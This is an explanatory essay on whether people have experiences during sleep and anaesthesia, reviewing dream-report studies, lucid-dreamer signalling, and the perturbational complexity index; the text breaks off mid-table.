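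Malcolm added that the only criterion for whether someone dreamed is that they tell a dream on waking, and that nothing exists to check the story against. He held that a man who had certain thoughts and feelings in a dream need not have had them while asleep, just as a man who dreamed of climbing a mountain did not climb one in his sleep. When researchers in the 1950s began to use REM sleep as a sign of dreaming, he objected that they were replacing the concept of dreaming with a new one.

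The comparison with the mountain is weak. Climbing requires a mountain and moving legs, which the sleeper lacks, but being terrified may require only that the person feel terror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* describes other replies from the time. Thomas Nagel said that Malcolm had at most described how we use the word "experience", which leaves open what goes on in our minds when we dream. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor said that we are often justified in believing in things we cannot directly check, if they belong to the simplest theory that predicts what we see. Malcolm does badly by that standard, because he has no explanation of why people wake up and tell dreams if they experience nothing while asleep.

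In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Daniel Dennett suggested that the brain might compose dreams without any experience, store them like cassettes, and insert one into memory at the moment of waking. The person would then remember a dream they had never experienced.

Dennett's best evidence was a kind of dream that builds up to an event in the bedroom. *What I make up when I wake up* (Rosen, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers dripped water on a sleeper's back. When he woke, he described a dream in which he was singing in an opera, saw the soprano struck by falling water, ran to her and then felt drops on his own back. The nineteenth-century scholar Alfred Maury dreamed a long story about the French Revolution that ended with his own execution at the guillotine, and woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. If Maury's dream unfolded at normal speed, the story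 was already leading to the guillotine before the headboard fell. On Dennett's proposal, the blow caused his brain to select a cassette with a suitable ending.

There are less drastic ways to explain Maury's dream. It might be a coincidence, since people retell striking cases and forget the rest, or dreams may be loose enough to include a bang or a drip whenever it comes. Rosen thinks sleepers do have experiences, but that the waking mind turns them into a better story. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *A retroselection theory of dreams*, is closer to Dennett. In her view, many brain processes run side by side during REM sleep, none of them either in or out of consciousness. On waking, the person picks one thread through the remaining scraps of memory, and there was no actual dream until then.

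### Signals from lucid dreamers

Dennett said that ordinary dream reports could not decide between his theory and the usual one, since both predict the same reports. Lucid dreamers, who know during a dream that they are dreaming, provide a test that does not rely on memory. They can signal during the dream because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles. Since the late 1970s, researchers have asked them to make an agreed pattern of eye movements, such as right-left-right-left, as soon as they realise they are dreaming, and have recorded the movements with electrodes beside the eyes.

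Researchers have used the same signals to mark when dreamers act in their dreams. *The new science of sleep*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which dreamers in a brain scanner signalled before clenching one hand in the dream and then the other, so researchers could compare their brain activity with that of awake people clenching their hands. In other experiments, dreamers timed their actions, which took slightly longer than they did when awake. This would be unexpected if the whole dream appeared in memory in an instant.

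*Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test. Teams in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands used speech, touch, beeps or flashing lights to put questions to sleepers whose recordings showed REM sleep. Some questions were simple sums, and one sleeper who was asked for eight minus six answered by moving his eyes from left to right twice. Six of the 36 people tested gave correct answers. Of the 158 attempts, 29 got a correct answer and about 60% got no answer.

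An inserted memory cannot explain these results, because the eyes moved before the sleeper woke, and the experimenters chose the questions after he had fallen asleep. Dennett had suggested that lucidity might be only an impression, formed on waking, that the dream had been composed with some intention. But an impression formed on waking could not enable a sleeper to do a sum before then. Malcolm could insist that anyone who answers a question is not sound asleep, as his behavioural criteria imply. But sleep scientists identify sleep by brain activity, so he would be defending a use of the word "asleep" rather than making a surprising claim about the people in the laboratory.

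A determined sceptic could still say that the signallers are partly awake. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, another review from 2024, argues that signalling almost always comes with arousal from sleep, and that lucid dreaming with signals may be a conscious way of waking up. Konkoly and colleagues confirmed REM sleep from the recordings, but conventional scoring assigns a single stage to each 30-second stretch, so it can miss short mixtures of sleep and waking.

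The sceptic can also accept that lucid dreams are experienced during sleep and apply the cassette theory only to ordinary ones. Rosen, who thinks the signals prove that experience occurs in sleep, concedes that they cannot verify non-lucid dreams. Researchers have also tried to match eye movements with the contents of ordinary dream reports, but the early positive results did not hold up. REM sleep behaviour disorder provides some evidence that ordinary dreams are experienced. The usual paralysis fails, and people punch or run in bed in ways that often match the dream they describe afterwards, though the movements could in principle be unconscious. The better reply to the sceptic is that lucid dreams often begin as ordinary ones, and the dreamer becomes lucid because something odd has just happened in the dream. The sceptic must then say that the brain inserted a false memory of the odd event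 at that moment, while the person was still asleep. This is possible, but it explains the case less well than supposing that the dreamer noticed the event.

Someone could deny that even a sleeper's correct answer to a sum shows experience, but the same doubt would apply to people who are awake. It is reasonable to conclude that people have experiences while asleep, including in ordinary dreams, and to be more cautious about the dream plots they report after waking.

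### Signals that patients forget

Surgical patients can also answer questions when they appear to be unconscious, and they usually don't remember it afterward. In the cuff test described earlier, known as the isolated forearm technique, 11% of Lennertz and Pryor's young adults responded, and none of them remembered the commands. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, puts the rate for adults in general at about 5% immediately after the breathing tube goes in, and higher in younger patients. The researchers who found this rate thought it was conservative.

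Far fewer patients remember anything. *Magnitude and Associated Factors of Awareness with Recall under General Anesthesia* (Tamire, Demelash and colleagues, 2019) cites a rate of 0.1–0.2% among low-risk patients. In the much larger sample of *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, a review committee confirmed 16 cases among 61,436 patients, or about one in 3,800. On these figures, about 25 to 200 patients respond to a command for every one who remembers being aware. The true ratio is uncertain because the patients and drugs differed, and because the forearm test covers a few minutes around a very stimulating procedure while the recall figures cover the whole operation, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of this size.

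Most of the responders probably had experiences, perhaps brief or dim ones, that they never stored or soon lost. A drugged brain could conceivably obey a simple command to squeeze without any experience, but this is harder to believe when a patient squeezes to say that she is in pain. She is answering a question about her own state, and outside the operating theatre we would take such an answer as good evidence of experience.

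Patients can also forget a procedure they were awake for. Doctors sometimes insert a breathing tube before giving general anesthesia. Most of the patients interviewed for *Awake intubation creates feelings of being in a vulnerable situation* remembered the tube going down, but a few had no memory of it, and one older man remembered nothing between going to the hospital and being back home.

The forearm test can miss experience too. A patient may be dreaming and not hear the command. Thompson notes that near the dose at which people lose consciousness, some drugs disrupt short-term memory so badly that a patient who is still aware may forget the command before carrying it out. The 5% therefore includes only people who were connected to their surroundings, understood the command and could act on it, and the share who had any experience may be larger.

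### Infantile amnesia

Most adults' earliest memory dates from around the age of three, and hardly anyone remembers anything from before two. Psychologists call this *infantile amnesia*. It doesn't show that toddlers lack experience. Two-year-olds laugh, complain and tell people what they want, which is strong evidence that they have experiences, and their later amnesia doesn't weaken it. A newborn's behaviour gives us much less evidence of experience, but her later amnesia is no better as evidence against it than the toddler's.

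For a long time the usual explanation was that the infant hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that adults need for remembering events, is too immature to store them. Tristan Yates, Nick Turk-Browne and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025). They used fMRI to scan 26 awake babies aged between four months and two years. Each baby saw photographs of faces, objects and scenes for a couple of seconds at a time. Later a photograph appeared again next to a new one of the same kind. If the baby looked longer at the old one, the researchers counted that as a sign of memory.

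Babies tended to look longer at a photograph they had seen before if their hippocampus had been more active when they first saw it. The effect was clear only in babies older than about a year. The brain can therefore start to store particular experiences at around 12 months, about two years before adults' typical earliest memory. Adults' amnesia for the years in between must then be at least partly due to losing the memories or failing to retrieve them. The test came soon after the first viewing, so it cannot show how long the memories last, and a baby might prefer a familiar picture without any experience of remembering it.

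Work on mice suggests that some early memories survive but cannot normally be retrieved. In *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice* (2018), Axel Guskjolen and colleagues gave infant mice mild shocks in a particular box. Mice this young soon forget the shocks and stop freezing when returned to the box. The researchers had made the neurons active during learning sensitive to light. When they used light to switch those neurons on up to three months later, the mice, by then adults, froze again. Nobody can run this experiment on people, and freezing does not show that a mouse consciously remembers anything.

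In babies under a year old, Yates and colleagues found no reliable sign that the hippocampus was storing the photographs. But people can have experiences that their brains cannot store for long. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. For the remaining 55 years of his life, he could form almost no new memories of events, yet he talked, joked and did crosswords, and people who met him did not doubt that he was having experiences. A newborn may also have experiences that she cannot store for long, or she may have none. Either way, she will remember nothing of her first day when she is an adult.

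## Dreams and bare awareness during sleep

Most of the evidence on how often sleepers have experiences comes from serial awakening, in which researchers wake volunteers many times a night and ask what they were experiencing just before waking.

### How a serial-awakening experiment works

In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm* (Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues, 2013), seven volunteers spent a total of 44 nights in the laboratory. A computer woke them with a sound every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever stage of sleep they were in. Later experiments use much the same procedure, though many wake people from only one chosen stage.

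Volunteers first learn the questions, often by answering them at home every morning for a week or two. In the laboratory they sleep in a cap of electrodes, as many as 256 in recent work, while a researcher in another room watches the recording. Once a volunteer has spent a few minutes in the right sleep stage, a computer wakes them with a sound lasting about a second and a half. They stay in bed with eyes closed, and a voice asks what was going through their mind just before the sound. They may describe an experience, report a white dream (the impression of having experienced something they can't recall), or say there was nothing. After a few more questions, about how long the experience seemed to last or how vivid it was, they go back to sleep. The researchers later compare the brain activity just before the different answers.

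Comparing awakenings that produce dream reports with those that don't is most informative when all of them come from the same stage of sleep. If researchers compare deep sleep with waking instead, any difference they find in the brain could arise because waking people move, respond, attend to their surroundings, carry out tasks and have different brain chemistry. A sleeper who is woken twice from N2 sleep, and reports a dream only the first time, was asleep, unresponsive and without a task on both occasions. However, she may have been more deeply asleep on one of them, or she may have dreamed both times and forgotten one dream.

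### How researchers stopped equating REM sleep with dreaming

In 1937 three American researchers, Loomis, Harvey and Hobart, woke a volunteer by turning a doorknob, and he said that someone had made a noise like a train. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, points out that the volunteer was in the deep sleep now called N3. The researchers attributed the dream to a minute of lighter sleep between the noise and the interview.

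After the discovery of REM sleep in the early 1950s, one large study obtained dream reports after 80% of REM awakenings and only 7% of NREM awakenings. A brain recording seemed enough to tell whether someone was dreaming. But in a 1959 study, people who remembered dreams on most nights reported dreams after 53% of NREM awakenings, compared with 17% for people who rarely remembered them. The psychologist David Foulkes then asked people what had been going through their minds instead of what they had been dreaming, and they described experiences after up to 70% of NREM awakenings.

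Defenders of the view that dreams occur only in REM sleep suggested that dreams reported from NREM sleep were memories of an earlier REM period, or that people had dreamed them while waking up. Foulkes answered the first suggestion by collecting dreams from sleepers who had not yet had a REM period. Tore Nielsen reviewed 35 studies in 2000 and found average recall rates of about 82% for REM sleep and 43% for NREM sleep.

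Stucky reviewed 69 studies published since then and found that people woken from N2 reported no experience about as often as people woken from N3, although N3 is the deeper stage. He also found that people recalled fewer experiences when an alarm woke them than when someone called their name, and more at home than in a laboratory. The alarm sounds after the experience, so it can't change whether the sleeper was having one. If the difference between alarms and names isn't caused by other differences between the studies, some people who report no experience must have had one and forgotten it.

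The largest collection of such data is the DREAM database, which Wong and colleagues published in 2025. Its first release pooled 20 datasets covering 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings. The table gives the results for 1,550 of those awakenings.

| Stage before waking | Awakenings | Described an experience | White dream | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| N2 | 861 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
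| N3 | 64 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| REM | 515 | 81% | 2% | 17% |

In about one in six awakenings from REM sleep, people say they had no experience, and they say so even less often when woken from N1. The figures for N3 are the least certain because they come from only 64 awakenings.

Wong and colleagues also trained computer programs to predict the reports from the last 30 seconds of EEG, using three electrodes. Given two randomly chosen recordings, one from before a report of an experience and one from before a report of nothing, the best programs ranked them correctly 59% of the time for NREM sleep and 70% for REM sleep. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the programs did better than chance, but much too poorly to tell whether a particular sleeper is having an experience.

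### Activity at the back of the cortex

Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017), in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, looked for the part of the brain whose activity distinguishes dreaming from dreamless sleep. They woke 32 people a total of 233 times in one experiment, and seven trained people a total of 815 times in another. They used scalp recordings to estimate where in the cortex the activity in the 20 seconds before each awakening came from.

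Slow activity (1–4 cycles a second) in a region at the back of the cortex was weaker before people reported an experience than before they reported none. The region, which the researchers called a "hot zone", covers parts of the occipital and parietal lobes. They found the same difference in REM sleep, though only ten people had given both kinds of report from that stage. In NREM sleep, fast activity in the region was also stronger when people reported an experience. If these results are right, someone can dream while the rest of the cortex produces slow waves, which would explain why dreams occur in sleep that looks deep on an ordinary recording.

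In a third experiment, seven new volunteers slept while a computer monitored this region and woke them from NREM sleep when activity there crossed a threshold. After the researchers discarded recordings with interference, 62 awakenings remained. The volunteers reported an experience after 33 of the 36 awakenings for which the computer predicted one, and no experience after 21 of the 26 for which it predicted none. Overall, 87% of the predictions were correct.

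The timing of the awakenings helps explain why that figure is better than the weak predictions from the DREAM database. The computer woke people only when the activity was clearly high or clearly low, and slow activity was about ten times stronger before the "nothing" predictions than before the others. Activity is probably less clear-cut for much of the night, and prediction is harder for a program that has to classify every recording, using data from three electrodes and several laboratories.

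Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objects that the experiments compare recalled dreams with everything else, so they can only show what the brain does before people recall a dream. Some volunteers who said "nothing" may have dreamed and forgotten. She notes that damage to an area within the posterior region has long been known to stop people reporting dreams, and that this area has a role in memory. She also counts 14 earlier studies that used the same method and disagreed with one another, none of which Siclari's team cited.

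If some people who reported "nothing" had forgotten their dreams, that alone would blur a real difference between dreaming and not dreaming. Ruby can explain the result without experience only if the posterior activity helps people remember. Siclari and colleagues have some evidence against this. Slow posterior activity was also weaker before white dreams, whose content people cannot recall, than before reports of nothing, and it did not differ between white dreams and dreams that people could describe. So the signal does not depend on remembering what the dream was about. But people who report a white dream still remember that there was something, and people who have forgotten even that would say "nothing". The white dreams therefore weaken Ruby's objection without removing it.

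A blinded test counted against the finding. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020), one team recorded nine sleepers and collected their reports. A second team, without seeing the reports, had to sort 54 one-minute NREM recordings into those that preceded reports of dreaming and those that preceded reports of no experience, with 27 of each. The second team received a little more information in each of five rounds, such as which recordings came from the same person, but it never did significantly better than chance. The test was small, and the first team had deliberately chosen simple, static dreams and matched the recordings for sleep stage, so the second team could have missed a modest difference. Still, the failure is worth taking seriously because Siclari's team had not analysed its first two experiments blind.

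Even if the posterior finding holds, it would not show that this region produces experience by itself. Sleep researcher Robert Stickgold told The Scientist, in *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, that the data showed only that the region was involved. He compared the stronger claim to saying that signing your name is done entirely by your thumb and index finger. The evidence so far supports using posterior activity as a marker to compare groups of awakenings, but not yet to tell whether a single sleeper is having an experience at a given moment.

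### Asking again when people say "nothing"

Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, took the unusual step of questioning people further after they had denied any experience. Their 44 healthy adults, aged 26 on average, each spent four nights in the laboratory. The researchers woke them only from N2, which gives a good mix of reports. They waited for at least five minutes of stable N2 and avoided the ten minutes after a REM period, so that people would not describe a dream left over from REM.

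Over 1,024 awakenings, the volunteers described an experience 432 times, reported a white dream 364 times, and reported no experience 228 times. When they reported no experience, the researchers asked whether they had had a sense of presence, defined as a feeling of being alive, or of perceiving the present moment or the passage of time. On average, people said yes about half the time, so they ultimately reported complete unconsciousness after only about 11% of all awakenings.

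The volunteers also rated, from 1 to 5, how deep their sleep had been and how sleepy they were. Sleep felt shallowest when they reported only a sense of presence. It felt about equally deep after dreams, white dreams and complete unconsciousness, although people were sleepiest after complete unconsciousness. As the night went on, slow activity declined as usual, yet people rated their sleep as deeper, and their dreams became more vivid and absorbing. Michalak and colleagues suggest that absorbing dreams help to keep sleep feeling deep. They only observed the two changing together, which doesn't establish this, but their results show that people who feel they slept deeply may well have been dreaming.

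The ratings give some reason to think that "presence" and "unconscious" described different states. But we would also expect these ratings if some volunteers had been close to waking when the alarm went off, since a person who is nearly awake will have a sense of being there. The brain recordings can't settle this, because the main analysis of them grouped both answers as "no experience".

The wording of the question is a bigger worry. Volunteers were asked it only after they had said there was nothing, and it is hard to deny having had a feeling of being alive. Individuals also varied widely in how often they said yes, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Their sleep may have differed this much, but it is at least as likely that they understood the question differently. They had read the definitions and practised the questionnaire for a week, which should have reduced misunderstanding,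 but they would also have learned from this that the researchers expected to find a sense of presence.

### White dreams

Researchers have disagreed about white dreams since the 1950s. A white dream could be an ordinary dream whose contents the sleeper forgot on waking. It could be an experience so faint or simple that there was little to remember. Or the sleeper may have experienced nothing and woken with the false impression of having experienced something.

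Siclari's recordings are evidence against the idea that white dreams are only a false impression of having dreamt, because activity in the posterior region was similar before white dreams and before dreams that people could describe. However, fast activity in frontal and parietal areas was stronger before recalled dreams than before white dreams, and fast activity did not differ between white dreams and reports of nothing. This could mean either that white dreams were stored less well in memory or that there was less experience to store.

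Michalak and colleagues asked volunteers who reported a white dream whether they felt they had forgotten something rich and detailed. On average, the volunteers said no about 70% of the time, which suggests that most white dreams are simple experiences. This is weaker evidence than a description would be, because the volunteers were judging an experience they couldn't remember.

Volunteers reported white dreams after 36% of awakenings in Michalak's study but after only 8% of N2 awakenings in the DREAM database. Sleepers are unlikely to differ that much between laboratories, so much of the gap probably comes from how researchers ask the question, train the volunteers and classify vague answers. It seems reasonable to treat a white dream as evidence of experience, but weaker evidence than a dream someone can describe.

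### Experience without dreaming

*Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (Windt, Nielsen and Thompson, 2016) argues that dreamless sleep can include experience, though people often use the term to mean sleep without any. The paper defines a dream as an experience in which the sleeper seems to be present in a hallucinated world, here and now. Sleepers can also have experiences that don't meet this definition.

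One kind of dreamless experience consists of isolated images, sounds, feelings of movement or thoughts, with no scene around them. These are common while people are falling asleep and in NREM sleep. Another kind consists of real sensations, such as a pain in the leg or a noise in the street, without a dream built around them. Windt and colleagues admit that some cases are neither clearly dreams nor clearly dreamless, such as a real pain that the sleeper feels in an imaginary place. The most disputed kind has no images, thoughts or sense of self. Some experienced meditators call this "witnessing sleep", and it resembles the awareness that Advaita philosophers attributed to all deep sleep.

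Much of the disagreement about whether consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep is therefore about how to define dreaming. Someone who was thinking about her tax return in her sleep when the alarm went off was not dreaming by the narrower definition, but she was by the broader one in the DREAM database, and she was having an experience either way. Windt and colleagues leave open whether some periods of sleep have no experience at all.

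Popular Science's *Can you be aware of nothing?* describes research by the philosopher Adriana Alcaraz-Sánchez and her colleagues on what they call objectless sleep experiences, which seem to the sleeper to be awareness of nothing in particular. The researchers surveyed 573 people online about unusual experiences in sleep, then interviewed 18 who said they had had an objectless one, using a technique designed to help people recall small details. All 18 described an episode without sensory content in which they knew only that they were aware. Some said their sense of self had dissolved. Others had a faint feeling of being "there" or were aware of a void, and a few described what sounds like a dream without a dream world.

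A void that one is aware of is arguably an object, so not all of these reports describe awareness without content. They also come from people who volunteered because they had had such experiences, and who described them long afterwards. The survey found no link with meditation, which makes it less likely that people were repeating what a teacher had told them to expect. It did find a link with lucid dreaming.

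In a later study, four people trained to stay aware as they fell asleep and to make an agreed eye movement when they succeeded. Portable EEG showed that some of their episodes of objectless awareness occurred in NREM sleep. An eye signal is good evidence that the person was aware at that moment, as it is for lucid dreamers in REM sleep, but it can't show that they were aware of nothing. The evidence makes it plausible that such states exist, but we can learn little from four trained people about how often they occur in anyone else.

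### Reasons to distrust the reports

Leading questions could raise the number of reported experiences. The usual opening question is neutral enough. More specific questions can catch moods or bare feelings that people would otherwise leave out, but they can also suggest them. In the experiment reported in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, researchers asked people who had reported nothing, or a white dream, whether they were sure. This follow-up is fairer because it does not suggest any particular experience.

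Grogginess works in the opposite direction. Liaukovich, Sazhin and colleagues (2022), in *Event-Related Potential Study of Recovery of Consciousness during Forced Awakening*, woke people and played sounds they were supposed to respond to. The alpha rhythm, a sign of relaxed wakefulness, returned first. People could respond to the sounds about 20 seconds later if woken from REM sleep, and about 25 seconds later if woken from deep sleep. *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients* cites an early brain-imaging study in which blood flow reached waking levels first in the brainstem and thalamus, and only minutes later in most of the cortex. A volunteer woken from deep sleep therefore has to remember and describe an experience before the brain is fully awake. Researchers discard the worst cases, but a person who seems alert enough to talk can still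 be too groggy to remember. This probably hides more experiences in deep sleep than in lighter sleep.

A reported experience might have begun with the alarm, or during a brief waking just before it. The alarm alone can't explain all of these experiences, because the differences that Siclari's team found were already present in the 20 seconds before it sounded. Brief waking is harder to exclude. In the DREAM data, an automatic program scored NREM sleep as somewhat more like waking when people went on to report an experience, and Wong and colleagues speculate that dreaming may involve a kind of "covert wake". If so, parts of the sleeping brain may be in a more wake-like state during dreams. The person would be asleep by the ordinary criteria and unresponsive to observers, so people who look completely asleep would still often be having experiences.

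The remaining worry is that people invent their dreams on waking. Siclari and colleagues tested this by comparing people's dream reports with their brain activity before waking. When volunteers woken from REM sleep reported a face, fast activity had been stronger in an area that responds to faces in waking life. Inventing the face after waking would not explain that earlier activity. They found similar matches for speech, for movement and for dreams set in a definite place. The statistics are weak, because there were only seven trained volunteers and none of the four results would remain significant after a strict correction for running four tests. But the researchers had predicted the area in each case, and all four results went in the predicted direction.

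### Sleepwalking and talking

People with NREM parasomnias, which include sleepwalking and sleep terrors, wake only partly from NREM sleep and may sit up, talk or leave the bed. Researchers can film this behaviour before the person gives a report, which provides another way to check what the person says.

In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 patients on an ordinary night and again after 25 hours without sleep, when they played sounds to provoke parasomnia episodes. Three experts agreed on 75 episodes, almost all from N3, and the researchers interviewed the patient immediately after 57 of them. Patients described an experience after 32 of these (56%), an experience without content after 14 (25%), and no experience after 11 (19%). These rates are close to those for ordinary awakenings from NREM sleep.

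Many of the experiences were frightening. One patient was trying to save ladybirds from dying, and another was looking for a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. The patient's report clearly matched their behaviour in 47% of the episodes with an experience and partly matched it in another 13%. A clear match is hard to explain as invention unless the patient remembered the movements and made up a story to fit them. Before the patient moved, the posterior region also showed less slow activity in episodes with an experience than in episodes without one. This comparison comes from the same research group and involves only 11 episodes without experience, so it supports the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

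In all but one of the cases with no reported experience, the patient showed some sign of surprise, such as a sudden start or a puzzled look, and in four the patient looked frightened. One man sat up looking terrified and said afterwards that he had only turned over in bed. He may have been terrified and forgotten it, or his brain may have produced the expression without any feeling. Nobody can tell which from the film. None of the patients left their beds, so the study provides little evidence about people who walk through the house or drive a car in their sleep.

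Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, recorded 79 episodes from 20 people, including many in which the person only talked. People reported an experience after 56% of the sleep-talking episodes and 47% of the others. Among the others, the figure was 61% for complex episodes, which involved purposeful movements, and 33% for simple ones. The counts of the two types add up to slightly more than 79, so these percentages are approximate. More elaborate behaviour seems to be better evidence of experience, though people reported no experience after a third or more of the complex episodes.

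### Words spoken to sleepers

Some lucid dreamers can answer questions in REM sleep, and sleepers can sometimes respond to speech without having a lucid dream.

In *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain* (2014), Kouider, Andrillon and colleagues asked volunteers to sort spoken words into animals and objects by pressing a button with one hand for each. The words kept playing as the volunteers fell asleep and stopped pressing. EEG showed that the sleepers' brains continued to prepare a movement of the correct hand, which required registering what the word meant. In 2023 Türker and colleagues asked 49 people, 27 of them with narcolepsy, to smile or frown during naps according to whether they heard a real word or a made-up one. Small contractions of the face muscles showed correct responses in most stages of sleep, although not in deep sleep among the healthy volunteers.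 Correct responses were more frequent when the EEG was more active just before the word.

Smiling at the right words during sleep is more like a patient's hand squeeze under anaesthesia than like preparation that shows only in brain activity. If we accept the squeeze as evidence of experience, it is hard to dismiss the smile altogether. But these volunteers had practised the task while awake, and people can sort words with little attention, so their responses are weaker evidence than an answer about how they feel. Preparation in the brain alone is weaker evidence still. Kouider's team took it to occur without awareness, though the sleepers' silence could not establish that either.

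Sound can also affect a sleeper without becoming part of the experience they report. Cataldi and colleagues obtained 18 descriptions of experiences from episodes that a sound had provoked, and only two possibly referred to the sound. A sleeper may likewise react to speech without being aware of the words, or fail to react while absorbed in a dream.

### How much of the night may be without experience

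A young adult might spend 5% of her sleep in N1, 50% in N2, 20% in N3 and 25% in REM sleep. If the rates of "no experience" reports in the DREAM database apply to her, roughly 31% of her sleep could be free of experience.

Other studies give very different answers. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives rates of 58% for N2 and 77% for N3, with dreams after 82% of REM awakenings. Those figures raise the share to about 49%. Using Michalak's 11% for N2 and the DREAM figures for the other stages lowers it to about 19%. It would fall to about 12% if half of the people who report nothing after other stages would also report a sense of presence when asked. The 12% figure deserves little weight because Michalak and colleagues asked only after N2.

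Going by people's reports, a fair estimate is therefore that a fifth to a half of the night passes without experience. The true share could be smaller, because some people must have had experiences and forgotten them, which is especially likely when they wake groggy from deep sleep. The lower estimates could also be too low, if many people said yes to the question about presence only because they were asked. Experience is most likely to be absent during N3 early in the night, when slow waves are strongest, but few studies have woken people then often enough to give a firm rate. Even in N3, about half of the people in the DREAM database described an experience, so looking deeply asleep and unresponsive is poor evidence that a sleeper is experiencing nothing.

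## Slow waves and response complexity as signs of experience

On average, neurons in the cortex and thalamus fire almost as often during NREM sleep as during quiet waking, and signals from the senses still reach the cortex. Yet people woken early in the night often report little or no experience. During generalised epileptic seizures, neurons across much of the cortex fire intensely and in step while the person is unconscious. The amount of brain activity is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is experiencing anything. Researchers have looked instead at whether distant parts of the cortex can still affect one another.

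### How slow waves could interrupt communication

In an awake person, cortical neurons fire irregularly and are nearly always ready to respond. In NREM sleep, slow waves interrupt this activity. During the *up-state* of each wave, neurons fire much as they do in waking, then fall silent for a fraction of a second during the *down-state*.

The usual explanation for the silence is that firing lets potassium flow out of a neuron, which makes the neuron harder to excite. This effect grows as the neuron keeps firing, until the neuron stops. During waking, chemicals such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline largely prevent this, but the cells that release them become less active as a person enters NREM sleep.

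When a sound activates a patch of cortex in an awake listener, neurons there send signals to distant areas, which respond and signal back, and the exchange can last several hundred milliseconds. In a sleeper, the first burst of firing triggers a down-state, so the patch falls silent before it can take part in an exchange. When it starts firing again, its activity has little to do with the sound. The exchange fails even though the patch's neurons may fire nearly as many times in an hour as they do in waking.

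Global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory all predict that a breakdown in communication would impair experience. Evidence of such a breakdown therefore does little to decide between them, but a marker that detects it doesn't depend on any one of them being right.

Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, tested whether communication between cortical areas breaks down in sleep. Six volunteers wore caps of 60 electrodes while a coil delivered magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. When they were awake, the response began under the coil after about 15 milliseconds, and waves of activity then moved for about 300 milliseconds between connected areas several centimetres apart. In NREM sleep the initial response was about twice as large, but it did not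 spread and had ended by 150 milliseconds. Reduced sensory input during sleep can't explain this, because the pulse acts directly on the cortex. However, the scalp recordings could not establish that down-states caused the difference, and the researchers also considered a block in the thalamus as a possible cause.

### From a magnetic pulse to a single number

To compare patients, a doctor needs a number as well as a map of where the activity went. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index for this purpose in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. Researchers calculate it in five steps.

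1. They deliver about 150 or more pulses to one spot on the cortex and average the EEG responses. Activity that the pulse did not cause mostly cancels out.
2. From the voltages on the scalp, a computer estimates the electric current at many points on the cortex.
3. The computer compares these currents with the currents before the pulse. It writes 1 wherever the difference is too large to put down to chance, and 0 everywhere else. This gives a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds.
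4. A compression method known as Lempel–Ziv, a relative of the one that makes zip files smaller, measures how much of the grid repeats itself.
5. The researchers divide the result by what they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of ones.

The formula is:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

- *c* is the number of phrases into which the Lempel–Ziv method divides the grid. More phrases mean less repetition.
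- *L* is the number of cells in the grid, and log₂(L) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give L.
- *H* is the source entropy, −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), where *p* is the share of cells that contain a 1. It equals 1 when half of the cells are ones, and about 0.47 when a tenth are.

PCI is the number of phrases in the string divided by L·H / log₂(L), the approximate number expected in a long random string. Dividing by H corrects for grids with few ones, which are easy to compress merely because most of their entries are zeros.

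Two 16-digit strings, each containing eight ones, show how the counting works. The method goes through each string from left to right, extending each phrase as long as it copies something that started earlier in the string and ending it at the first digit that breaks the copy.

| String | Phrases | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 | 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75 |
| 0110100011101001 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 01001 | 6 | 6 × 4 / 16 = 1.5 |

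In the regular string, the digits after the first two copy the beginning, so they form a single phrase. Both strings have the same amount of "activity", but the irregular one scores twice as high.

The scores themselves are not meaningful, because the normalisation is meant for long strings, where a perfectly regular string should score close to 0 and a random one close to 1. An alternating pattern a million digits long would still have only three phrases and would score about 0.00006.

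PCI can be low for two reasons, and Casali and colleagues found both in one volunteer during NREM sleep. A moderate pulse produced a brief response close to the coil, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a slow wave that involved much of the cortex, but PCI was still only 0.23 because many areas responded in much the same way. When the volunteer was awake, the moderate pulse gave a PCI of 0.51. A high PCI therefore requires a response that spreads and also varies across areas and over time.

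### Scores in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI from 208 recordings of 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia (midazolam, xenon or propofol) | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Lighter sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
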